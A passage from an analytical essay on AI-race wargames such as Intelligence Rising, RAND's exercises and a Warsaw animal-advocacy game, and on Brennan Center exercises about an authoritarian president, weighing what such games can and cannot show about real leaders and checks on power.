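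The check may have encouraged some defections. A player who hadn't thought of cheating received a private offer to cheat, along with an estimate of how easy it would be. Real governments don't need to be reminded that they could cheat, but they have to recruit people for a secret project and keep them quiet, while a player in the game only has to give one answer.

Good verification also means giving up other moves, because a team that uses one of its two actions on inspections can't use it to hire researchers or build up its defences. The facilitators think the best chance lies in recognising the danger early, building trust over years, and then signing a treaty with rigorous checks on both states and companies. Even when a treaty held, they typically still rolled dice to decide whether the finished AI was safe.

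### Promising that the losing side will survive

A runner-up has less reason to attack if it expects to keep its own government after its rival wins. The facilitators therefore came to think that the best outcomes often require guarantees of each state's autonomy. These guarantees would have to protect both democratic and non-democratic governments, and leaders on both sides would have to accept that a system they oppose may last indefinitely.

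The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They say running the game made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially with such an agreement in place. They think losing the race but keeping Western autonomy would be far better than a global catastrophe.

The winner could break its promises once it had RTAI. In the facilitators' example, China promises that if it develops RTAI first, it will still let Western states develop their own, perhaps with some restrictions. Once China has RTAI, the Western states may have no way to enforce that promise.

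The facilitators suggest building the promise into the AI systems, so that the winner's system would keep it. Each side would have to help design these measures, then inspect the other's work to make sure they were in place. Rival states would have to open their most sensitive military technology to each other, which they have never done to that degree.

The promise doesn't have to be certain to be kept to prevent an attack. Suppose the leader's system has an 80% chance of being safe. An attack by the runner-up has a 40% chance of restoring an even race, which is worth 50 to the runner-up, and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0. Attacking is then worth 20, so the runner-up should hold back if life under a winner with safe AI is worth more than 25. If that life is worth 60 when the winner keeps the promise and 5 when it doesn't, the runner-up should hold back as long as it thinks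 the promise has more than about a 36% chance of being kept.

A state that expects its attack to succeed will need more reassurance. If an attack had an 80% chance of restoring an even race, the runner-up would need to believe the promise had at least an 82% chance of lasting. A promise is therefore most useful when each side can also defend itself.

The calculation may make the terms look easier to settle than they are. If China wins, it might not want Western states to have independent RTAI, and they would then depend on a Chinese system that could carry over practices such as censorship. The same problem arises in reverse if the United States wins. States also disagree about what belongs to them. The facilitators mention Taiwan, the conflict between North and South Korea, and Russia's attempts to annex territory, and don't know whether the danger from AI would make such disputes easier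 to resolve.

The facilitators don't report how many games had such a guarantee or how often it held. Players willing to offer one may also have been less likely to attack anyway. And the guarantee limits concentration of power only between states. If the American and Chinese governments each promise to leave the other alone, neither rules the world, but each may gain far more power over its own citizens.

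### Pausing early and refusing to wait at the end

Some teams paused AI development before the last stage of the technology tree, which gave them time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators say these pauses frequently led to better outcomes. But no team with a finished RTAI system accepted the facilitators' offer to delay deployment over imminent safety concerns.

These findings are compatible because the two choices come at different times. Before the last stage, nobody has RTAI, several turns may remain, and the main competitors can agree to stop together. At deployment, one team has a finished system and must decide alone whether to deploy it, while a rival may be about to finish its own and end the game.

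Suppose a company has a system with a 70% chance of being safe, and one more turn of safety work would raise that to 90%. During that turn, a rival has a 70% chance of finishing and deploying a system that is safe only 60% of the time. If the company deploys now, the world has a 70% chance of a good ending. If it waits, the chance is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

Even a company that cared only about safety would gain nothing by waiting, and one that wanted to win would lose a lot. If an agreement reliably stopped the rival, the company could raise the chance of a good ending to 90% by waiting.

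The 2021 game fits this explanation, because China spent years checking its AI only after defeating its rivals. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause, both main competitors also stop before they reach superintelligence.

The games are weaker evidence that early pauses cause good endings. Groups that agreed to pause were probably more cautious and cooperative throughout. The facilitators don't say how many groups paused. They describe early pauses as "perhaps less realistic", so players might find pausing easier than real leaders would.

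A pause has to last to be useful. In some games, strong action on AI safety in the early turns later gave way to other policy goals, and the facilitators worry that real governments could become complacent in the same way.

### Players who championed safety

In almost every game, at least one actor championed AI safety, though sometimes only from the middle of the game. Some did so out of conviction, which may have been the players' own, since many came from circles concerned about AI risk. Others may have wanted the soft power of a reputation for responsibility.

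The facilitators think these champions often played a crucial role in making AI safer, but a good ending was still far from certain. Safety research helps everyone only if the team that finishes first can use it. Other teams may keep their work secret because publishing it could reveal how to build more capable systems. The leading team may lack the skill to apply the research, or the time to adapt it to a different kind of system.

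Competitors can use a champion's published safety research without contributing to it. The champion may even fall behind, since researchers it assigns to safety can't work on the next advance. The facilitators still think it worthwhile for some teams to do this work, even if others take advantage of them.

A champion could make the last safety roll easier to pass without changing how many teams controlled RTAI. In the 2021 game, the player who had done the most safety work was also the one who openly broke the Singapore Agreement.

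Audits could have done more to limit secret projects by letting outsiders inspect what companies were really building. The facilitators think the widespread deception in the games is a strong argument for rigorous audits of companies pursuing RTAI, but players rarely prioritized them, probably partly because an audit takes up an action and brings no immediate advantage. An audit also exposes only the company that agrees to it. If the American government audits Alphabet, it learns nothing about Tencent and may slow its own side down.

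### Elections

Elections are the only regular check on a leader's power in Intelligence Rising. Every two turns, or four years of game time, a dice roll decides whether the American government changes hands. The facilitator considers events in the story, such as unemployment, unrest, the state of the economy and foreign interference.

Voters seldom used this power to decide what happened with AI. AI was an issue in American politics from the first or second turn, but it decided a presidential election in only a few games, and then only at the end. Companies usually moved too fast for the public to keep up.

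The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements, and that these games tended to end badly. In the turn after the election, the new president often broke with the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on agreements his predecessor had signed. American players also spent actions trying to get themselves or their party's next candidate elected, especially in the turn before a vote.

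A long pause has to last through several elections. If each election has a 40% chance of changing the governing party, the party that signed an agreement stays in office through two elections only 36% of the time.

The part about Republicans is weaker evidence about real politics than it may appear. How much an election disrupted the game depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and their portrayals varied widely. Even American participants found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Most participants were also young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, who may have had strong views about how a Republican president would behave.

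The facilitators judge elections by their effect on safety and agreements, so they see a change of president mostly as a drawback. But it may help prevent the concentration of power. A president who has secretly gained control of a company's AI can use it for years if nobody can vote him out, and a successor could end the arrangement. The facilitators don't describe any game in which this happened. In their account, China behaved more consistently because its players never had to face voters.

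### Animal advocates in Warsaw

Most people affected by advanced AI will have neither their own model nor authority over a company that has one. Teams in this position had few useful moves in the early free-form games. A game that Sentient Futures ran in Warsaw in September 2025 gave such teams more to do.

Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours. They took roles in governments, AI companies, meat and alternative-protein companies, advocacy groups, funders and the media. The organisers had adapted the AI 2027 exercise but moved the start to January 2029, under J. D. Vance's administration. In the scenario, China was introducing "Golden Wing", an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

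Advocates launched huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but these had little effect on consumers because chicken was cheap and plentiful. An undercover investigation in China also failed. The European Union had more success when it used its regulations to keep Golden Wing chicken out, and China responded by offering a cage-free version. Europe's control over access to its market gave it bargaining power that the campaigners lacked.

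The campaigners also had to defend their organisations. The American government revoked or froze some groups' tax-exempt status, largely after lobbying by the meat industry, which had warned of the groups' effect on the economy. Major funders then paused support for animal rights groups. It became essential for these groups to form an early coalition with those seeking better conditions on farms. According to *AGI animals wargame*, the crackdowns and governments' fears of unrest as war approached left little room for mass mobilisation.

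Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked at first, but after the announcement of AGI, the company no longer needed them, and the government ordered their dismissal. Strikers have power only while their work is hard to replace, so advanced AI can remove this check on a company's leaders just as the leaders' power grows most.

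Money gave the movement more lasting influence. Some AI company employees who sympathised with it became extremely rich and gave it hundreds of millions of dollars, helped by their early relationships with its funders. The movement therefore gained from the wealth that AI had concentrated, but it came to depend on a few donors.

One donor, acting alone, tried to assassinate the president, and parts of the media and the public treated the attacker as an anti-hero. A participant later said that rogue actors had a large but unpredictable influence on the game.

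None of this slowed the race itself. The United States tightened chip export controls, and China expanded its chip production and made a deal with Europe for components. The two countries agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and the game was heading towards a world war. An earlier version of the animal game had ended similarly.

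The Warsaw game is only indirect evidence about checks on power, because the advocates were trying to help animals, not to limit who controlled AI. One participant said the animal groups were "woefully underprepared", and a team with a strategy might have used the early rounds better. All the players came from the animal movement, including those playing the governments that suppressed it, so hostility to the cause doesn't explain the harsh result, though the players' pessimism about governments may have contributed.

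### Protesters, customers and insurers

In RAND's Societal Warfare games, players acting as government policymakers struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond. The Chinese campaign in the scenario succeeded because the people it targeted already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its claims were convincing.

This is dangerous for genuine protesters, since a government that can't tell them from a foreign operation may suppress both, or ignore the protesters' complaints because a rival state repeats them. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, with support for retraining workers and credible safety commitments from AI companies. It also recommends that the government and AI developers form partnerships before a crisis, which could make it harder for the government to judge complaints against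 those companies neutrally.

In RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as business and civil society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI, according to RAND's 2026 report on the scenario. RAND's report on economic and societal impacts covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, some using this scenario and others about an economic crisis. The players included former officials, executives, leaders of civil society groups and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

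They repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling very powerful AI could resist oversight, gain control of political processes and concentrate enough wealth to destabilise democracy. They seem to have found corporate power more plausible than the players of Intelligence Rising did, perhaps because they were discussing influence over governments rather than control of the world.

RAND recommends that governments be able to test the most advanced AI systems themselves, without relying on what the companies report, and that they have plans for dealing with dominant companies, ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention. It also recommends coordinating AI taxation internationally, so that companies can't escape it by moving. All three recommendations require a government that is willing to act against companies it may depend on.

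*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses a literature review, interviews and observations from five RAND exercises to identify what business and civil society could do under existing laws and market conditions. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of their business. For example, a bank could refuse to buy an AI system unless its developer had documented the case for its safety, and an insurer could charge more without that documentation. Unions, employers, charities and community groups could help people through job losses and provide reliable information about AI.

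Unlike a strike, pressure from customers can work on a company that doesn't need human workers, but the company must still need customers. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to its AI has reason to accept customers' conditions. A company has much less reason to do so if it keeps its best system private and uses it for its own research or for a government that pays all its costs.

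Competition between countries weakens this pressure further. Players in RAND's 26 games saw that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could reduce the United States' economic and political influence, and they found no easy way to resolve this. Customers who insisted on slower, safer AI would face the same objection that Chinese and American leaders raised against a pause, that somebody else would go ahead without them.

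## What the games can and cannot show about the world

The races, thefts and broken treaties in these games are evidence about real governments and companies only if what players do is a good guide to what real leaders would do. To conclude that real leaders would probably behave as the players did, you need six premises:

1. Players choose as real leaders would.
2. The players and the games are a fair sample.
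3. The rules reward what the world rewards.
4. The facilitator resolves moves as the world would.
5. Everyone who could change the outcome has a seat at the table.
6. The published accounts are accurate.

A claim that something *could* happen needs much less than this.

### Players and the leaders they play

Role-play seems to help people predict what others will do in a conflict. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices predicted decisions very badly when only asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position. When people took the roles and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones much more often, probably because one person can't easily think through how several opponents will respond to each other.

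This is a reason to prefer a game to an expert's guess, but the guesses that the games beat were poor. The researchers were also able to compare each role-play with what actually happened, which nobody can do yet for a race to RTAI.

Other experiments that Avin and colleagues cite found that people judge the same material differently depending on their role. So a role changes how a player thinks, but it makes her think like a president only if she knows something about presidents. In the first games with fixed roles, many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but few knew this about the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI lab. This gap is serious because the games' findings about control depend heavily on when companies cooperate with a government and when they deceive it.

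The games are also weak evidence about China. Of the 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 21 had clients in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, though eight games were fully remote. Recruiting Chinese players would help, but nationality alone doesn't make someone good at a role, since Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

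The players were also far from a random group. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often see AI as a major threat. The facilitators think the players' expertise made the games more realistic. It probably did on technical matters, but people who have spent years worrying about AI races may also expect everyone else to race. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he still wanted to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

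Almost every game had a champion of safety, but this is weak evidence about real companies because many players already cared about AI safety. Yet when these players had a finished RTAI system, they never delayed deploying it over immediate safety concerns. The choice of players is a poor explanation for this result, since their concern for safety should have made a delay more likely. The rules could still explain it, because a team that waits may lose the game.

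The facilitators found that players in government struggled to invent effective regulation, but the study leaves out the games that had a policy tree of ready-made measures. Governments might have looked more capable in those games. Players in later years also knew more about AI risk when they arrived, which shifted the games towards races and coordination problems. A trend across the 43 games may therefore reflect the players as much as the technology.

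### What the rules reward

The facilitators write that deception is to be expected in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is another's loss, though they add in a footnote that Intelligence Rising is only "implicitly" zero-sum. Strictly speaking, it isn't zero-sum, because all four teams can lose together. But one American player in the 2021 game thought that either one team would win or everybody would lose, and anyone who believes that has little reason to keep a treaty.

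How much players value a shared ending can change whether they race or cooperate. Suppose a team thinks it has a 30% chance of winning alone if it races, and a 50% chance of a good ending for everyone if it cooperates. If a shared ending counts as a full win, the team should cooperate. If it counts as half a win, cooperating is worth only as much as a 25% chance of winning, so the team should race. Real leaders may also see AI as a contest with one winner, in which case rules that favor a sole winner are realistic. But games that build in this assumption can't confirm it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

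The finding that governments can't keep up also reflects how the game was built. The designers deliberately had companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate early or plan for what is coming. In most games, companies outpaced governments. This shows that players seldom overcame the disadvantage, but it isn't evidence that real governments have the same one.

In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, so that players would feel what rapid change is like. By 2024 they thought the fast version had been surprisingly close to events. That success concerns the speed of the technology, not who controls it.

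The designers were less successful in choosing the companies. The game focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while small startups produced much of the most innovative AI. Microsoft was included mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the designers assumed the partnership would last. Because the game treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one team, it could not show which of them would control the AI. By 2025, Axios was describing games with teams for companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

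### Designers who also rule on the moves

The facilitators acknowledge that running a game they helped design means "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks.

Drawing conclusions from the games risks circular reasoning. A facilitator who expects races to end in conflict may rule that an ambiguous naval move causes a crisis, then base his view of races partly on that crisis. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about races, particularly about a direct military conflict over AI. Some of that worry may come from their own rulings.

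Professional wargamers can partly remedy facilitator bias by appointing a "white cell", one or more people whose job in the game is to adjudicate. They can do this when they need objectivity or expect players to distrust the facilitator. In Intelligence Rising, whoever runs the game usually adjudicates. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues asked players at the end to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. This is a useful check, but players who share the facilitator's outlook are unlikely to notice how it affects the rulings.

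Teams in Intelligence Rising write down their policy actions, so researchers could test fairly easily how much the facilitator matters. They could give the same actions and the same state of the world to several adjudicators working separately, including constitutional lawyers and former officials. If the adjudicators disagreed widely about whether a president could seize Alphabet, the results of past seizures in the game would reflect the facilitators' judgment more than the law.

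### Missing seats

The problems so far mostly distort what appears in a game, but leaving a role without its own player can keep something from appearing at all. If three people jointly play the American government, a general can't refuse the president's order unless the team decides that he does, and no faction can hide a plan from the others. So we would learn almost nothing about how likely a coup inside a government or company is from 43 games without one.

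Power struggles do happen inside AI companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days. A single team playing OpenAI in a game would have had no reason to act out this conflict.

When a game gives players separate roles within an organisation, they use them. The 2019 version of Intelligence Rising had two characters for each government and company, and Avin and colleagues report stable alliances between characters within organisations and between the heads of rival AI labs. An alliance with a rival lab's head is an option that a team playing a whole company doesn't have.

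Courts, legislatures and voters don't have seats either, and appear only as dice rolls that stop or allow what the government wants. This means they can't offer the president an alternative, agree to half of what he asks, or warn a governor before the order arrives.

The designers reply that a few teams are enough because power over AI is so unequal. They cite the early free-form games, in which adding weaker teams rarely changed the outcome.

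This evidence is partly circular, because in a free-form game the facilitator decides what each move achieves. If he thinks a campaign group has little influence over an AI company, he will rule that its campaign fails, and the game will seem to confirm his opinion. The early games also left a limited record. Avin and colleagues wrote at the time that the free-form format made patterns hard to identify, and that varying the roles let them explore different stories. Those stories may all have ended with the same companies building the most advanced AI, but who has power can change even when the winner of the race does not. For example, a court might stop a president from using AI against his opponents.

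The reply also applies only to absent actors that have neither advanced AI research nor authority over it. Congress and the courts have authority over AI companies, and a lab's senior researchers have access to the systems. The reply therefore gives no reason to leave them out, whatever happened to the campaign groups in the early games.

The Warsaw game, which a different organisation ran, gives the designers some support, because its campaigners didn't slow the race either. The designers claim only that the effect of extra actors may be marginal, and they recommend a full-scale wargame with many more actors where possible. Their evidence is a fair reason to leave campaigners out of a four-hour game about who builds RTAI first, but a much weaker reason to leave them out of a game about who can abuse it.

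Including players who represent neither governments nor companies needn't make a game much longer. In December 2024 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour AI game for thirty students and staff. Five teams played world powers and technology companies, while two other players took the roles of an environmental activist and an investigative journalist looking for questionable deals.

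### Exercises with the resisters at the table

The best example of what those seats can add comes from five tabletop exercises about an authoritarian president of the United States, not about AI. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute at New York University, held them in May and June 2024. According to the center's *The Democracy Futures Project*, the 175 participants represented the cabinet, the military chain of command, Congress, the judiciary, state and local governments, the news media and civil society.

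The journalist Barton Gellman led the exercises with Rosa Brooks, a former Defense Department official, and the historian Nils Gilman. Gellman describes them in a Brennan Center article. About 35 people played in each six-hour session, split into a Red team for the president's side, a Blue team for the opposition, and nonaligned players such as judges. The organisers asked the people playing the president, all Republicans or former Republicans, to follow Donald Trump's public promises.

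Brooks writes in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* that the organisers matched roles to careers, so former senators played senators and retired four-star generals played four-star generals. The organisers of similar games about the 2020 election told WBUR (2020) they wanted players who knew from experience how a campaign, a party or a company such as Facebook would behave.

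One exercise began on Inauguration Day 2025, with protests in many cities. The president invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the armed forces inside the country to suppress a rebellion, and ordered every state's National Guard into federal service. Gellman's account includes many kinds of resistance:

| Who resisted | What they did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue players | Challenged the order in court | The judge dismissed the case, because courts leave this decision to the president |
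| The Blue House of Representatives | Moved to cut off money for troops in American cities | The attorney general found a way to use existing funds |
| The Blue governor | Deployed her Guard herself first, then urged its commander to disobey the president | Added to the pressure against a national call-up |
| The Red governor | Objected because he needed his Guard, many of them police officers and paramedics, at home | Added to the pressure against a national call-up |
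| The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer | Asked what the mission was and when soldiers could use force | The president fired him |
| Another senior general | Warned that the call-up would use about half the forces set aside for foreign emergencies | The president fired him too |
| Protest organisers and clergy | Kept the crowds peaceful and stood between them and the soldiers | A dice roll largely averted bloodshed |

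The president abandoned the full national call-up, the defence secretary drafted orders that weren't illegal on their face, and military leaders headed off talk of lethal measures. But Gellman writes that nothing came close to stopping the president from crushing the demonstrations by force.

These players produced a smaller deployment with milder orders that still achieved most of what the president wanted, whereas a dice check for "opposition in Congress" would have either blocked the call-up or let it through. They also resisted for reasons an organiser might not think of. The Red governor did not oppose the president's goals, but he wanted his police officers and paramedics back.

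The other games were less reassuring. In two of the five, the Red team overwhelmed its opponents by acting on many fronts at once. Career prosecutors who objected to baseless charges resigned or lost their jobs, and the attorney general found willing replacements. In the game about deporting migrants, the opposition put most of its effort into lawsuits that were too slow to matter.

Ordinary administrative obstacles often slowed the Red team down. Brooks reports in The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* that mass detention failed for lack of money and infrastructure, and that government employees delayed some of the worst plans by asking about logistics, budgets and legal authority. Peaceful protests often backfired, because the president's side could use deepfakes and provocateurs to portray them as violent. The opposition had no leader. Activists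 distrusted the leaders in Congress, civil society groups competed for funding, and most business leaders and civil servants avoided attention.

Giving resisters a seat doesn't guarantee that they win, and a game can show how each kind of resistance fails. The result about administration may matter most for AI. Generals and civil servants could delay the president because he needed them to carry out his orders. An AI that could do their work would take away much of their power to delay him, and an AI strategy game that represents the whole government as one team can't show that loss.

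### Two accounts of the same governor

The Brennan Center exercises are open to the same objections as the AI games. They started with an authoritarian president, so they can't show how likely one is, and the Brennan Center said it wasn't predicting who would win the election.

The retired Republican legislator who played the Red governor wrote an account of the game in Peach Pundit, *How Federalism Could Stave Off An Authoritarian President*. The organisers had told the players to "win the game", which he took to mean protecting his own re-election and ambitions. Before play began, he arranged a deal in which Congress would pay for more police if the president didn't invoke the Insurrection Act. The president refused it, against the advice of his military advisers.

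At lunch the organisers asked the governor why he wasn't more compliant, and the president's player urged him to act more like Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas or Greg Abbott of Texas. In the afternoon the president addressed him as Abbott and asked for Texas troops to put down protests in California. The governor refused again. The president's team then tried to bring false criminal charges against him, but the game master didn't allow it.

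He thought that the organisers' picture of Republicans was a caricature and that he was the realistic one. But he also admits that he worried about what the organisers would publish and wanted to show that the states could restrain a president. Peter Keisler, a former acting attorney general under George W. Bush who played the Red attorney general, disagreed about realism. Swanson (2024) quotes Keisler as saying that the Insurrection Act scenario "wasn't a fanciful or unrealistic scenario".

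Later events went against both the governor and the games. In October 2025 the real Governor Abbott authorised the president to call up 400 Texas Guard members for use in other states, so the organisers had the better idea of how he would behave. But federal courts then blocked the deployment in Illinois, although lawsuits had achieved little in the exercises. (The president hadn't invoked the Insurrection Act, which would have made the government's legal position stronger.)

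Galen, who took part in the exercises, described them in *America's Dark Future* (2024). A month into the new presidency, he wrote that too much of what the participants had learned was coming true. Nobody seems to have systematically compared the exercises with later events, which would mean also counting what the exercises got wrong.

The accounts of the Guard exercise also differ in emphasis. The legislator writes that the president's team said afterwards the governors had thwarted its plans, and that he hadn't seen this in the Brennan Center's published material. Gellman mentions the Red governor's objection as one move among many. Brooks counts the governors' joint resistance as good news. All three may be accurate, but each on its own would give a reader a different idea of how strong the states were.

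Confidentiality makes such comparisons rare. The organisers held participants to an embargo, which lifted when Gellman's article came out, so the public read the leaders' version first. Other games have stricter rules. The columnist Edward Luce played the media in a 2020 election game under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it or who was there. Political Wire's *Could This Election Capsize America?* (2020) reports that he couldn't name the organiser or the players and asked readers to "take it from me" that the exercise was credible. Without names, readers can't judge whether the players knew their roles.

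The study of Intelligence Rising lists its clients only by type, such as "AI company" or "think tank", so outsiders can't easily check the facilitators' accounts with those players. Participants also have causes of their own. In The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, written before the election, one participant drew the lesson that people should do everything they could to get out the vote for Kamala Harris.

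Intelligence Rising's facilitators base their claims about how the game changes players on impressions they formed during and just after play. They mention separate research that uses surveys and interviews to measure this more rigorously, but its results don't seem to be published yet. Even if that research shows that players learn from the game, it won't show that what they learn is true.

### What a game can show without giving odds

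A game can show that a move is possible without a fair sample of players or realistic dice, as long as a player has a good reason to make the move and the world would allow it. The attorney general who found money after Congress had cut it off is useful evidence even if most attorneys general would have given up, because a legislature that relies on its control of spending now knows which source of money to close off.

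Games can also expose questions that nobody has answered. In the Brennan Center's deportation game, players asked whether city police could stop federal marshals from rounding up people who couldn't prove their legal status. The players, who had held offices like the ones they were playing, hadn't considered this and had no answer. An AI game with lawyers and generals at the table might raise similar questions, such as who could lawfully order a company's engineers to hand over a model.

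Most of the objections don't apply to conflicts of interest either, because these come from an actor's position. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging an asset the government had paid for. Ministers also had no independent way to assess the danger and had to rely on the developer's own, possibly biased, assessment. Any government that both invests in an AI company and regulates it will face the same conflict, whoever plays the ministers. The same applies to the American partnerships in Intelligence Rising, which often left the company in charge of deployment.

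A move that never occurs is much weaker evidence than one that does, especially when no player had the role or the motive to make it. Organisers can test whether the game's design explains the absence by changing one condition at a time. Elizabeth Bartels, whose 2020 dissertation on policy games the facilitators cite, calls games that compare how decisions change with the circumstances "alternative conditions" games. Intelligence Rising could run with and without a separate defence secretary, or with a player in place of the congressional dice check. If internal plots appeared only when those roles were added, their absence from the four-team version would have been a result of its design.

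Avin and colleagues argue that people should take even strange endings seriously, because readers tend to reject predictions that don't match their own and later accept the same events once they have happened. But players may also overestimate the chance of a disaster because they have spent six hours playing through it and can easily remember it.

Games about the 2020 election were useful as warnings but could mislead as forecasts. In June 2020 a group of Democrats and Republicans met online to play out what might happen if Trump refused to accept defeat. One of them said that all of their scenarios had ended in "street-level violence and political impasse", according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *A bipartisan group secretly gathered to game out a contested Trump-Biden election* (2020). Trump did refuse to concede, and a crowd attacked the Capitol, but Congress finished certifying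 the result within a day of the attack and Joe Biden took office on schedule. Anyone who had read the games' results as a probability would have expected a lasting impasse.
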